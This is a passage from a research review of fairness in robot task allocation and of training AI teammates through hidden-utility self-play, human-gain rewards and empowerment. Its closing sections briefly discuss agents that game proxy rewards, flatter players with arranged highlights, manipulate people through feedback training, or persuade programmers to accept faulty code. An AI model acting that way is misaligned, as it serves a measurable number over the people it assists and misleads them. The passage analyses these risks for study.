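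Splitting both the six problems and the six objects evenly would meet all three standards. But each partner would then be bad at half its subtasks, so the team would probably take longer than if each did what it was good at.

### What onlookers consider fair

*Unfair! Perceptions of Fairness in Human-Robot Teams* (Chang, Trafton and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such measures match people's judgments. The study extended the measures to a team of one robot and two people, and compared the two people with each other because people tend to compare themselves with those in a similar position.

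Each of 95 online participants watched a one-minute animation of Chris, Pat and a robot preparing a restaurant. There were six boxes to move, six rugs to vacuum and six bunches of flowers to cut. Chris was best at moving boxes, Pat was best at cutting flowers, and the robot was equally good at everything. The researchers used two measures:

capability gap = (boxes Chris moved ÷ 6) − (bunches Pat cut ÷ 6)

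time gap = (robot's time with Chris − robot's time with Pat) ÷ (robot's time with Chris + robot's time with Pat)

"Time with Chris" means time the robot spent on the same kind of job as Chris. The study used four animations, one for each combination of even or uneven capability and even or uneven time. When capability was uneven, the robot moved so many boxes that Chris got only three, while Pat cut all six bunches, a capability gap of −0.5. When time was uneven, the robot spent all its time with Chris, a time gap of 1. Everyone in the animations did six jobs, so the study didn't test equality of workload.

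Participants rated the robot's fairness twice on a scale from 1 to 7, first for how it spent its time and then for whether people did what they were best at.

| Question | Even capability | Uneven capability | Even time | Uneven time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair in how it spent its time | 5.33 | 4.51 | 5.59 | 4.17 |
| Fair in letting people do what they were best at | 5.61 | 4.14 | 5.55 | 4.11 |

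The measures tracked people's judgments, but each judgment also depended on the other measure. When the question was only about capability, uneven time lowered the rating by 1.44 points, almost as much as uneven capability did (1.47). Chang and colleagues call this a bleed-over effect. Because of it, a low rating on one kind of fairness doesn't show a designer what to fix, since something else may have annoyed the person.

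It's also unclear who the capability gap is unfair to, so a robot could detect an imbalance with this measure but be unable to determine whom to help. Chang and colleagues justify the measure by saying that people prefer jobs they are good at, which would mean Chris lost out. But they describe the uneven version as unfair to Pat, who did more of the jobs that Pat was best at. One participant who thought about it longer decided that the robot had "robbed Chris of his chance to do only what he was good at".

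### Balancing fairness and speed

The people in that study judged a team they didn't belong to, but Chang, Baraka and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams*, asked people about their own share of the work. Participants decorated cookies in a virtual bakery with a teammate they thought was a person in the next room, but who was actually a program. A simulated robot decided who decorated which cookies. Some cookies were easy because participants could drag whole letters into place, while others required them to build each letter by clicking individual squares. The cookies also had themes that people might love or hate, such as a local football team or its rival.

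The researchers first tried a robot that equalized how much skill the two teammates contributed and how much of the work they liked they each got. They simulated 500,000 random teams and selected the 7,072 in which this robot should have seemed much fairer than one that considered only speed. They then gave each of six participants a simulated teammate based on one of these teams.

People rated the equalizing robot's fairness at 3.33 out of 7, when it should have earned a 7, and the speed-only robot's at 2.67. Teams also completed fewer cookies with the equalizing robot, averaging 19 instead of 25. Chang and colleagues suggest that the fastest team members wanted more of the work they were best at, but equalizing skill gave them less.

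Their second attempt, the Fair-Efficient Algorithm, uses a different idea of fairness from the psychologist John Stacy Adams. In Adams's theory of equity, people compare what they get out of a job with what they put in, and consider it fair if the ratio is the same for everyone. The algorithm measures what a person gets by how much they like their assigned work, and what they put in by their skill:

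equity ratio = sum of (liking × rounds of that work) ÷ sum of the person's speeds at all kinds of work

The equity gap is the difference between the two teammates' ratios, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The robot picks the plan with the highest reward:

reward = 0.70 × efficiency + 0.30 × (1 − equity gap)

Efficiency is the average speed at which people do the work they are given. In an invented example, two people share eight rounds of letter cookies and eight of square cookies. The first works at a speed of 0.9 on letters and 0.3 on squares, but prefers squares (0.9) to letters (0.1). The second works at 0.7 on letters and 0.3 on squares, and prefers letters (0.6) to squares (0.3). Suppose an unscaled gap of 2 counts as 1.

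| Plan | Efficiency | Equity ratios | Scaled gap | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person does all the letters, second all the squares | 0.60 | 0.67 and 2.40 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Each does four rounds of both | 0.55 | 3.33 and 3.60 | 0.13 | 0.65 |

The robot chooses the even split. Efficiency has the larger weight, but it hardly differs between the plans, so the equity gap determines the choice. The formula can also give a good score to a bad plan. If both people get only work they hate, their ratios may be equal, and no other part of the reward measures how much they enjoy the work.

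In further simulations, the algorithm made the most difference in teams like this one, where the faster person dislikes the job they are fastest at and the other person likes the job they do best. The speed-only robot never gave the slower person the job they did best, but the new one did about a third of the time. When both people preferred the work they were good at, the two robots made similar plans.

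Seven people then tried both robots. All seven were the faster member of their team and preferred the work they were slower at.

| | Speed-only robot | Fair-Efficient Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Cookies completed by the team | 16.3 | 14.5 |
| Participant's rounds of preferred work (out of 8) | 0 | 3.6 |
| Fair about preferences (1 to 7) | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| Fair about capabilities (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 5.1 |
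| Fair overall (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.0 |

Participants noticed that the new robot considered their preferences, though the instructions had told them which robot did so. They rated the two robots almost equally fair overall. Only the last four participants said which robot they would rather work with next time, and they split two to two. These results are much weaker than the paper's summary, which suggests that people will prefer an agent that balances efficiency and fairness. Participants also worked with the speed-only robot first, so practice may have helped the other one.

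Chang and colleagues attribute the disagreement with the 2021 results to point of view, because onlookers consider it fair to balance people's use of their strengths but a skilled team member may not. That is plausible, but the jobs also differed. In the restaurant, Chris and Pat had different strengths, so both could do what they were best at. In the bakery, both teammates were best at letters, so giving one person more of them meant giving the other fewer. Asking onlookers to rate recordings of the bakery sessions would separate the two explanations. It would also help to ask the slower teammate, who had the most to gain from a fairer robot, but a program always filled that role in these studies.

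### A guaranteed share of turns

When only one person can work at a time, a robot that hands out turns may favor whoever scores the most. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (Claure, Chen and colleagues, 2019) presents a rule that favors the better player but guarantees everyone a minimum share.

They started from a standard problem called the multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts and has to divide a limited number of pulls between trying them all and using the one that seems best. Here the machines are people and a pull is a turn. A common solution gives the next turn to the person with the highest index:

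index = average score per turn + 2 × √(ln T ÷ n)

T is the total number of turns in the game and n is the number this person has had. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which is larger for people the program has seen less of. Over a long game the bonus matters less and less, so a weaker player rarely gets another turn.

To prevent this, the program divides the game into blocks and reserves one turn in each block for every player. With two players and a guaranteed share of 25%, a block has four turns. The first is reserved for one player and the third for the other, while the second and fourth go to whoever has the higher index. With a 33% guarantee, only one turn in three is unreserved, and with 50% the players alternate. No player ever falls more than one turn below their guaranteed share. A second version of the rule assigns the guaranteed turns at random, so it meets the guarantee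 only on average.

Claure and colleagues also proved a limit on how much the program loses by having to learn who is better. They compare it with an ideal program that reserves the same turns but gives every free turn to the better player. For K people and T turns, the worst-case expected loss grows roughly in line with √(T × K × ln T). This grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per turn shrinks toward zero in a long game.

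That figure leaves out the points lost to the guarantee itself, because the ideal program loses them too. If one player averages 10 points a turn and the other 6, always choosing the first earns 10 per turn. Guaranteeing each player at least 25% of the turns lowers the average to 9, and guaranteeing 50% lowers it to 8. This assumes that people play equally well however many turns they get.

### Trust and the weaker player

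Claure and colleagues tested the rule with 282 people, who played Tetris online in pairs. In Tetris, players fit falling pieces together to complete rows. The program handed out 30 turns of seven pieces each, with a guaranteed share of 25%, 33% or 50%. After the game, the researchers labeled the player who had performed better "strong" and the other "weak".

Weak players trusted the system significantly more with a 33% guarantee than with 25%. The paper reports p = 0.025 for the overall effect on trust, but its F value gives about 0.045, so the evidence is weaker than reported. Ratings of fairness didn't differ significantly between the three guarantees. At 25%, however, weak players found their share less fair than strong players did (3.97 versus 4.82 on a seven-point scale). Some weak players accepted getting fewer turns because the other player was better. One person whose turns alternated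 wrote that "it made me feel I was making an equal contribution to the game".

The differences may be small because the three guarantees led to fairly similar games. With 30 turns, the uncertainty bonus is large. By the published formula, a player who has had 20 turns gets the next free turn only by averaging 0.34 more per turn, on a scale from 0 to 1, than a player who has had 10. So even the free turns went to both players quite often, and a pilot version with no guarantee divided the pieces much as the 25% version did.

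Claure and colleagues expected more equal turns to lower team scores, but the scores didn't differ significantly, and the median was highest when players alternated. Weak players scored less per turn with the 25% guarantee, and the researchers suggest that these players stopped trying as hard. But a player with a few unlucky early turns would then have had fewer chances to improve their average, and might have ended up in the weak group for that reason.

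### One block in ten

In a later experiment, some players got far fewer turns, regardless of skill. Claure, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *The social consequences of Machine Allocation Behavior*, had 116 pairs play Tetris for at least five minutes. In some pairs, each player placed half of the blocks. In the others, a randomly chosen player placed 90% and the partner 10%. A program always assigned the blocks, but the researchers told some participants that an AI was doing it and others that a person was.

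| | 10% of blocks | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share they thought they had | 24% | 55% | 70% |
| Closeness to the other player (1 to 7) | 2.73 | 3.57 | 3.47 |
| Closeness to the allocator (1 to 7) | 2.56 | 3.20 | 3.73 |
| Fairness of the distribution (1 to 5) | 2.81 | 3.66 | 3.84 |
| Fairness of the procedure (1 to 5) | 2.80 | 3.41 | 3.47 |
| Points per turn | 7.3 | 10.1 | 27.8 |

Players who received few blocks felt less close to their human partner, even though the partner did not control the distribution. A machine that divides work unevenly can therefore harm relations between the people as well as their opinion of the machine. Players with 90% of the blocks rated the distribution about as fair as those with half, so a team's average fairness rating may hide how the person with the smallest share feels.

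Believing the allocator was human did not significantly affect the fairness ratings, although in the Lego experiments it had mattered whether the co-leader was a robot. Claure and colleagues report that the type of allocator affected how dominant favored players thought their partners were, but the paper contradicts itself about the direction of the effect.

Unequal pairs averaged a higher team score, 896 points to 548. In the paper's regression, the gain was only 194 points for pairs who thought an AI was in charge, with a standard error of 175, so the difference in that group could be chance. The same table implies an average gain of about 340 points across both kinds of allocator, with a standard error of about 122, which is harder to attribute to chance. But either player could end the game after five minutes, so some of the gain may come from pairs who played for longer.

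Bowyer's *AI in Tetris Game Alters Player Perception and Performance* quotes the lead researcher, Houston Claure, as saying that a team does better if a strong player gets most of the blocks, and that someone who gets 90% of them improves with practice. Of these two reasons, only practice can explain the average result, because the favored player was as likely to be the weaker one as the stronger. Differences in the players' plans may also explain it. One may want to clear single rows while the other builds up a stack to clear several at once, and players who keep swapping after a block or two can ruin each other's work.

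That could also explain why equal turns didn't lower the score in the earlier experiment, where each turn lasted seven pieces and a player had time to carry out a plan. If so, longer turns may allow designers to give people equal shares without lowering the score.

### Unfair early or unfair late

Both Tetris studies asked about fairness only at the end. In *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction*, Claure, Candon and colleagues (2024) studied how judgments of fairness develop over time. Forty people each played three two-minute games of Space Invaders, in which players shoot at alien ships, against a robot called Shutter. A second robot, Nao, helped one player at a time by shooting the aliens on that player's side. Participants earned an extra dollar for each game they won, and there was no team score.

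In the first game, Nao switched sides after every ten aliens. In the other two, it helped only one player for a full minute, either in the first half of the game or in the second, and divided its help equally in the other half. For 20 participants the favored player was always Shutter, and for the other 20 it was always the participant. After each game, people watched a recording that stopped three times. At each stop they rated how fair Nao's support had been so far, from 1 to 5, and at the end they rated the whole game.

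| | 5 seconds | 60 seconds | 119 seconds | Whole game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair in the first half | 2.88 | 1.92 | 2.22 | 1.60 |
| Unfair in the second half | 2.82 | 3.28 | 1.82 | 1.63 |

When Nao divided its help equally throughout, people's ratings didn't change significantly during the game, and their average rating for the whole game was 3.48. A minute of one-sided help lowered ratings sharply whenever it came. After an unfair start, a minute of equal help restored about a third of the loss, but this recovery wasn't statistically significant. It also disappeared in the whole-game ratings, although these covered only one more second of play than the ratings at the last stop. Whole-game ratings were almost identical whether the unfairness came early or late, though the researchers had expected late unfairness to count for more.

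People rated the one-sided games as unfair even when Nao had helped them. Their ratings for the whole game were somewhat higher than those from people who had seen Shutter get the help (2.45 against 1.96), but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). In Tetris, however, players who got 90% of the blocks saw little wrong with the split. Having an advantage may bother people more in a contest, where helping one side spoils the result, than in a team that shares a score.

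People gave their ratings after the game, when they already knew how it had ended, so the ratings aren't truly moment by moment. Everyone also played the equal game first, which may have made the later games look worse by comparison.

### Unfairness as evidence of bias

*Towards a Cognitive Model for Inferring Dynamic Fairness Perception*, by Ahmad and Fukuchi (2026), offers an explanation for this pattern. In their model, people treat each of the robot's actions as evidence of whom it favors. The robot is assumed to act as if it were maximizing

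α × benefit to the person + (1 − α) × benefit to the competitor

An α of 0.5 means that the robot values both equally, and an α near 0 means that it cares almost only about the competitor. The person can't see α, so they start with a spread of possible values. After each action, they give more weight to the values that made the action likely, following Bayes' rule. Perceived fairness then depends on their average estimate of α and on their confidence in it:

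fairness = (1 − confidence) × 0.5 + confidence × g(estimate)

The function g is 1 when the estimate of α is 0.5, and falls to 0 as the estimate approaches 0 or 1. Confidence rises as the range of plausible values narrows. At the start, someone might estimate α at 0.5 with a confidence of 0.2, which gives a fairness of 0.6. After watching the robot alternate, they might still estimate 0.5 but with a confidence of 0.8, which raises fairness to 0.9. If the robot had instead kept helping the competitor, so that g fell to 0.1, a confidence of 0.8 would give a fairness of 0.18.

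In simulations, the model reproduced the main trends from the Space Invaders study: a slight rise when help was equal, a sharp drop after an unfair start with little recovery, and a late collapse when the unfairness came in the second half. Ahmad and Fukuchi explain the weak recovery by saying that a long run of help for one side is very unlikely to happen by chance, so the observer learns a lot from it. Another, simpler reason is that the model assumes α never changes, so old evidence counts as much as new. If the competitor gets help the first ten times and the next ten are split evenly, the person has still been helped only five times out of 20.

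The model should end up with almost the same fairness estimate whether the unfair minute comes first or last, because the total evidence is nearly the same. This fits the whole-game ratings of 1.60 and 1.63. But a person might reasonably decide that the robot has changed, which the model doesn't allow for. Longer experiments could show whether people forgive a robot after an hour or a week of equal treatment.

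Ahmad and Fukuchi collected no new data from people, and they compared only the general shape of the curves. The model treats the two recipients symmetrically, so it can't represent people minding unfairness more when they are its victims. Ahmad and Fukuchi suggest that a robot could use such a model to predict how the people it helps will judge a series of decisions.

To apply to teams, the model would need to include reasons for an unequal split other than favoritism. Some of the weaker Tetris players thought the program gave their partner more turns because the partner was better, and they accepted that. Because the model includes only favoritism, it would predict that these players saw the program as biased. A robot that relied on the model might give up points to avoid a complaint that it could have prevented with a one-sentence explanation.

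## Training agents to serve a teammate's own aims

The robots that divide up assembly jobs or turns follow formulas that researchers wrote for a few known tasks. A fast game has too many situations for such formulas, so the agent has to learn from its reward how to help. Hidden-utility self-play gives the agent's practice partners aims of their own and leaves the agent's reward unchanged. Human-gain training rewards the agent when a player gets more of what players say they want. Empowerment rewards the agent for keeping the person's actions influential, whatever the person wants.

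### Practice partners with likes and dislikes

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, the source of the tomato-soup example, introduced hidden-utility self-play in 2023. To prepare an agent for people such as the player who dislikes onions, the researchers trained stand-ins for them. Each stand-in is a program with its own reward, which the agent can't see:

stand-in's reward = w₀ × points for deliveries + w₁ × onions put in pots + w₂ × plates filled + …

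The weights are random. In the onion-soup kitchens, the weight on the score, w₀, is 0 or 1, so some stand-ins get no reward for the score. Putting an onion in a pot and filling a plate with soup can each be worth −10, 0 or 10. Delivering a soup can carry a penalty of 10, separate from the points the delivery brings.

The researchers trained 36 stand-ins, each alongside a second cook that pursued the score. Many turned out alike, so they kept only 18. To choose them, they counted how often each stand-in caused each event, started with one at random, and repeatedly added the one whose counts differed most from those already chosen. Then they added 18 ordinary partners of varying skill that pursue only the score. The final agent practiced with random members of this pool. It has a memory of the game so far, so it can learn to work out what kind of partner it has from that partner's moves.

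In this invented example, a stand-in likes plating. It gains 10 points for filling a plate, loses 10 for each onion it puts in a pot, and gets the usual 20 per delivery. The table shows what one soup is worth to each cook.

| How the soup gets made | Stand-in's reward | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cooks; the stand-in plates and serves | 30 | 20 |
| The agent does everything | 20 | 20 |
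| The stand-in does everything | 0 | 20 |
| The stand-in cooks; the agent plates and serves | −10 | 20 |

This stand-in learns to wait by the pot with a plate and not to fetch onions. The agent earns 20 points per soup whoever does the plating, so it learns to accommodate its partner's wish to plate only if doing so produces more soups. If both cooks go for plates, the pots stay empty for longer and the team might make four soups in a round. If the agent brings onions and leaves the plating to the stand-in, the team might make six, so the agent learns to do that. But if the agent could make seven soups by working alone, it would learn to do so and leave the stand-in with nothing to plate.

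The tomato kitchen is a partial exception. Agents there also earned small rewards for useful steps, such as fetching a tomato when a pot already held only tomatoes. These rewards faded to zero during training in the other kitchens, but only fell by half in this one. The rival agents had the same rewards and still never added a tomato to a pot of tomatoes when they played with people. The difference therefore probably came from the practice partners.

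The researchers also prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward would lead a cook to play that way. The proof allows a different reward in every situation, but the actual stand-ins have weights for about a dozen events at most. The proof also doesn't cover people who change how they play as they get to know the agent.

### How people judged the adaptable cook

Sixty volunteers, most of them new to Overcooked, tested the agent and three rivals, with 12 people in each of five kitchens. They first played freely and ranked the agents by how much each one assisted. Then they played 24 games, aiming for the highest possible score.

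The hidden-utility agent scored about as well as the other agents in the two simplest kitchens and better in two harder ones. In Counter Circuit it averaged about 155 points, compared with about 134 for the next best agent. In the tomato kitchen, the researchers also paired the agents with a scripted cook that put only tomatoes in the pots. The hidden-utility agent averaged 278 points with this cook, and none of the others reached 25. With people who made onion soup there, it scored 340 points, close to the best rival's 344, so learning to work with partners who prefer tomatoes had lowered its score only slightly.

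People ranked the hidden-utility agent above every rival in four of the five kitchens. In one of these, Asymmetric Advantages, the scores were about equal, so something besides the score may have mattered. However, people gave their rankings after free play, and the agents' scores may have differed more when nobody was trying to win. In Coordination Ring, people ranked a rival higher, even though the hidden-utility agent was the only one that made way when the two cooks blocked each other. With 12 people per kitchen, a few different rankings could have changed that order.

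In earlier trials, people felt uncomfortable with an agent much faster than themselves because they could contribute little to the score. The researchers therefore made every agent wait seven steps before each step it took. They had to set this delay by hand because practice with the stand-ins hadn't taught the agent to leave people enough to do. We shouldn't expect it to, since the agent earns nothing for doing so.

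The good results in Counter Circuit are also hard to reconcile with those of Biswas and colleagues, whose students scored far lower there with a hidden-utility agent. The two tests may have differed in game length, agent speed or training details.

Later work, such as TALENTS, still trains agents with practice partners that have preferences. Behavior Shaping, by McDonald and Gonzalez, instead puts the random weights on the agent's own jobs.

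### Rewarding the agent for what it adds

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, put the human teammate's aims into the agent's reward. They used Honor of Kings, a battle game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. They first asked 30 experienced players to vote for their goals. A high MVP score, which rates a player's own performance, got more votes than winning. The other favorites were taking part in team fights, collecting resources, and achieving highlights such as killing several opponents in a row.

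Gao and colleagues tried the obvious approach of giving the agent a bonus whenever the player made progress toward these personal goals. The agent followed its partner around for entire games, and the team won far less often. They attribute this to misplaced credit. Good players get kills and resources without help, so the agent can collect the bonus without doing anything useful.

Their solution is to estimate first what the player would achieve anyway. They recorded games in which a program that imitates strong human players teamed up with the original agents, which had learned only to win. A network learned to predict from any situation how much progress this imitation player would go on to make. The gain is then

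gain = player's actual progress − predicted progress with the original agents

In the second stage, the agents practiced with the imitation player in half of their games and with one another in the rest, so that they wouldn't forget how to win. A second network estimated the average gain from actions that help. The agent learned from

learning signal = advantage for winning + 2 × (gain − average helpful gain)

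where the advantage is how much better an action turned out for the team than expected.

In an invented example, a player about to fight two opponents would normally collect 4 more points toward their goals. If an agent helps and the player collects 7, the gain is 3. If helpful actions in this situation add 2 points on average, the agent's bonus is 2 × (3 − 2) = 2. If the agent wanders off and the player still collects 4, the gain is 0 and the agent gets no credit.

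This account of why the method works is probably incomplete. Subtracting from the reward an amount that depends only on the situation makes learning less noisy, but on average it doesn't change which actions the training favors. The simple version of the agent already subtracted a running estimate of the player's progress, so the improvement should come mostly from steadier learning or from filtering out the actions that didn't help.

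### More highlights, fewer wins

Each of the 30 players then tested the agents in 20 matches, with four agents as teammates. Half of the players were in the top 1% and half in the top 30%. They weren't told which agents they had, and they rated their teammates from 1 to 5 after each match.

| | Top 1%, original agents | Top 1%, human-gain agents | Top 30%, original agents | Top 30%, human-gain agents |
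|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.9 | 10.3 | 7.4 | 9.1 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.3 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Gaming experience | 3.1 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Overall preference | 3.1 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 4.0 |

Players made more progress toward all four personal goals with the human-gain agents than with the original agents. The weaker group got a higher MVP score with the human-gain agents than the stronger group did with the original ones. Players also enjoyed the games much more. A rating of 3 meant close to playing with human teammates, and both groups rated the human-gain agents above 3.

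The drop in win rate is probably real, because it also fell slightly when the agents played 10,000 games with the imitation player. The lower percentage alone could be chance. The percentages fit 150 matches per column, and over that many matches, gaps of four or five points aren't unusual between equally strong teams.

This is better evidence than the Overcooked comparisons that people can prefer a partner with a lower team score, because the ratings rose while the wins didn't. However, players only rated their teammates and didn't pick any for a further match. The instructions may also have influenced the ratings. Players read that their teammates would help them achieve their individual goals, and one of the four questions was about how far the agent had done so.

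The original agents were also unusually inconsiderate. One player said they "frequently left me feeling isolated and undervalued". Any partner that responded to the player at all might have produced much of the same improvement.

To limit the losses, Gao and colleagues had the agent help with the player's personal goals only when it estimated that the team's chances of winning were above a threshold. In games with the imitation player, a higher threshold brought more wins but less progress on the personal goals. A designer or the player still has to choose the threshold.

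### Keeping the person's options open

Both of these methods need a list of things people might want. Empowerment, an idea from 2005, doesn't. It measures how much a person's actions can change what happens next:

empowerment = the highest possible value of I(actions; later state)

I(actions; later state) = H(later state) − H(later state | actions)

H is entropy, here in bits, the measure of variety that Siu and colleagues applied to Hanabi moves. I is mutual information, or how much knowing the person's actions reduces uncertainty about the outcome. It is high when many outcomes are possible and the person's actions determine which one occurs. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach.

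*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and doors C and D lead to the same room. Suppose the person can go through one open door or stay where they are.

| Doors the robot opens | Places the person can end up | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 bits |
| B | 2 | 1 bit |
| B and C | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| All four | 3 | 1.58 bits |

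The robot should open B and C. It doesn't need to guess which room the person wants, and it gains nothing from opening the other two doors.

Du and colleagues first tested this on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in the center. An assistant that moved blocks to raise the person's empowerment freed them and got them to their goal in every trial. Another assistant, which tried to infer the goal, failed half the time when any square might be the goal, sometimes because it had put a block on the goal. But when there were only two possible goals, it always succeeded, and the person needed about half as many steps. So empowerment is mainly useful when the person's goal is hard to guess.

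### Twenty pilots and an unsteady lander

Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a falling spacecraft onto a landing site. A copilot program could override the player's commands but didn't have the site's location. It received a reward for successful landings and a small bonus for empowerment. Calculating true empowerment would have been too slow, so the researchers simulated ten random continuations from each state and measured how widely the craft's final positions varied.

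Each person played 50 games with this copilot and 50 with one that had no bonus. The landing rate was 33% with the bonus and 17% without it. With the bonus, people agreed more strongly that the copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.6 on a seven-point scale). They also agreed more that they had enough control (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. The copilot steadied the craft, and according to participants' comments it did so partly by weakening their control of the left and right thrusters.

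The clearest benefit was in the score. The evidence of a benefit to role autonomy is weak, although the copilot's bonus was meant to keep people in control. A steadier craft may be easier to direct even if it obeys fewer of the player's commands, so a measure of control can rise while people feel little freer.

### Influence that people actually use

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses a version called effective empowerment, which measures the influence of what the person actually does rather than the most influence they could have. Someone who goes through B half the time and C half the time has 1 bit, while someone who always goes through C has 0 bits, because we already know what they will do.

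This version is easier to learn from observation. One network learns how likely each later state is, given the situation and the person's action, and another learns how likely it is without knowing the action. The agent's reward is

reward = log [P(later state | situation, person's action) ÷ P(later state | situation)]

If the person puts an onion in a pot, and this raises the chance of a full pot from 40% to 80%, the reward is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. The agent also gets credit for later rewards, so it can learn to create situations in which the person's actions will matter.

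The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, more effective empowerment guarantees the person a higher minimum average reward. But the average covers every goal the person might have, with the goals spread evenly over all possible states, so the result guarantees little for a person with one particular goal, such as a cook who wants to serve soup.

In Overcooked, the agent played with a program that imitates human players. It averaged 91 points in Cramped Room, compared with 69 for an agent that moved at random and 39 for one that tried to infer the person's reward. In Coordination Ring, the random agent averaged 6 points and this agent averaged 8, which is less than one soup is worth. It waited there for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. This follows the partner's lead but is slower. No real people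 took part, so we don't know whether they would find such a partner considerate or slow.

### A coding assistant that stops early

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. Such assistants often write a long block that begins well and then makes a decision the programmer wouldn't have made. Ellis and colleagues reason that typing predictable words gives the programmer little influence, so the assistant should write those words and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

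To create training examples, they cut a program at a random point and have a language model calculate how likely the original continuation is, one token (a short piece of text) at a time. They keep the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold, and train the assistant to write exactly that much. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.98 and 0.50. The product of the first three is 0.84, and the product of all four is 0.42. With a threshold of 0.80, the assistant learns to write three tokens and stop.

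Predictability is only a rough guide to influence. The unpredictability of the next token sets a mathematical upper limit on its influence, so a predictable token can't matter much, but being hard to predict doesn't guarantee that a token matters. For example, a variable's name may be hard to guess but have no effect on how the program works, and the method would still leave it to the programmer.

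Eighteen people each spent 15 minutes using the trained assistant on a Python problem and another 15 using an untrained version that wrote at most 20 tokens at a time. Neither they nor the researcher knew which version was which. Fourteen participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more.

| | Trained assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
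| Average length in characters | 44 | 82 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

These figures imply that people accepted about 17 suggestions from the trained assistant and about 21 from the other. They preferred the assistant that wrote less of their program, which fits a wish for role autonomy, but they may just have liked fewer and shorter interruptions. Testing a third assistant that stopped just as early, but at random points, would show whether it matters where the assistant stops. The researchers' simulations did include short suggestions, and the trained assistant led to more correct programs there, but a language model played the programmer.

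The human study also used a much looser threshold than the simulations, about 6% instead of 80%, because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it. They apparently wanted an assistant that would sometimes guess.

### When the aim in training is the wrong one

All three methods replace what the person wants with a number a program can calculate, and the agent learns to raise that number whether or not the person benefits. Siu and colleagues' proposal to reward Hanabi agents for varied moves has the same weakness.

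With hidden-utility self-play, the main danger is a badly chosen list of events. Taking a plate can earn a stand-in 10 points even if it leaves the plate on a counter, so a weight meant to represent a love of plating may produce a cook that leaves plates all over the kitchen. No event represents the wish to know what the partner will do next or to have enough time to work unhurried. The researchers acknowledge that choosing events takes knowledge of the game. A missing event does limited harm, however, because the agent still pursues the score and only lacks practice with people who have that wish.

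The same mistake matters more in human-gain training, where the agent pursues the listed goals directly. Every player got help with the same four goals, even any who would rather practice a difficult skill or play a supporting role. The goals can also conflict with winning, as they did for the agent that followed its partner everywhere. On a team with several people, helping one may also hurt another. In one match, a human-gain agent left a monster for the player to kill, giving up the resources. If it had kept another human teammate away from the monster, the reward would still have counted only the first player's gain.

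Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this problem for empowerment. They simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on small grids, and compared the bystander's empowerment with its level when the assistant moved at random. When the assistant maximized the user's empowerment, the bystander lost some in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. These rates are hard to interpret because they count any loss, however small, so an assistant with no consistent effect on the bystander might also show a loss about half the time.

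One assistant stopped on the square the bystander was trying to reach. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go to that corner. When the researchers rewarded the assistant equally for the user's and the bystander's empowerment, the bystander often gained, but the user reached fewer goals. These results all come from simulations with no real people.

Even with one person, more influence isn't always welcome. Du and colleagues found that if the bonus for empowerment was too large, the copilot overrode the player, who wanted to land, and hovered. A craft in the air can still go almost anywhere, while one that has landed has no choices left. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and can then travel to fewer places. An assistant shouldn't discourage them from having the child to preserve their freedom to travel. Influence can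 also be a burden, as it was for the Lego builders who had to assign every job.

Effective empowerment also has a problem with people who know what they want. A cook who always plates the soup is predictable, so their choice adds little to the agent's reward. The agent could earn more by creating situations where the cook hesitates. It would be worth testing with real people whether agents learn to do this.

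A developer could train an agent on an estimate of how satisfied people are, instead of counting events or measuring influence. Gao and colleagues suggest learning players' goals from human feedback when nobody can list those goals. An agent trained this way may learn to please people without helping them. Ellis and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on user feedback led to manipulation. In their own simulations, they found a milder version of the problem. For two of the three models they tested, very short suggestions were accepted about as much as the trained assistant's suggestions but led to fewer correct programs.

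Human-gain agents might flatter players too, by giving them highlights they did little to earn. Players may have enjoyed these highlights because they felt skilled, and we don't know whether they would have enjoyed them as much if they had known their teammates were arranging them. An experimenter could test this by explaining the training to half the players before the match and checking whether they gave lower ratings than the other half.

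One safeguard is to check the agent against a result that it can't improve by pleasing people. Ellis and colleagues give an assistant no credit for an incorrect program. For a correct one, the score is

score = 0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

If the programmer reads 500 suggested tokens and writes 100, the exponent is 100 and the score is about 0.90. An assistant that persuades people to accept faulty code scores zero, however many suggestions they accept. But the formula lowers the score for every token the person writes, so an assistant would score lower for leaving the interesting part to someone who enjoys writing code.

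## How much performance people give up for enjoyable work

An AI that leaves the interesting part of a job to a person may get a worse result than one that does everything itself. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy people would give up so that someone else could do enjoyable work. Participants acting as managers gave up some accuracy, but less when a project was important.

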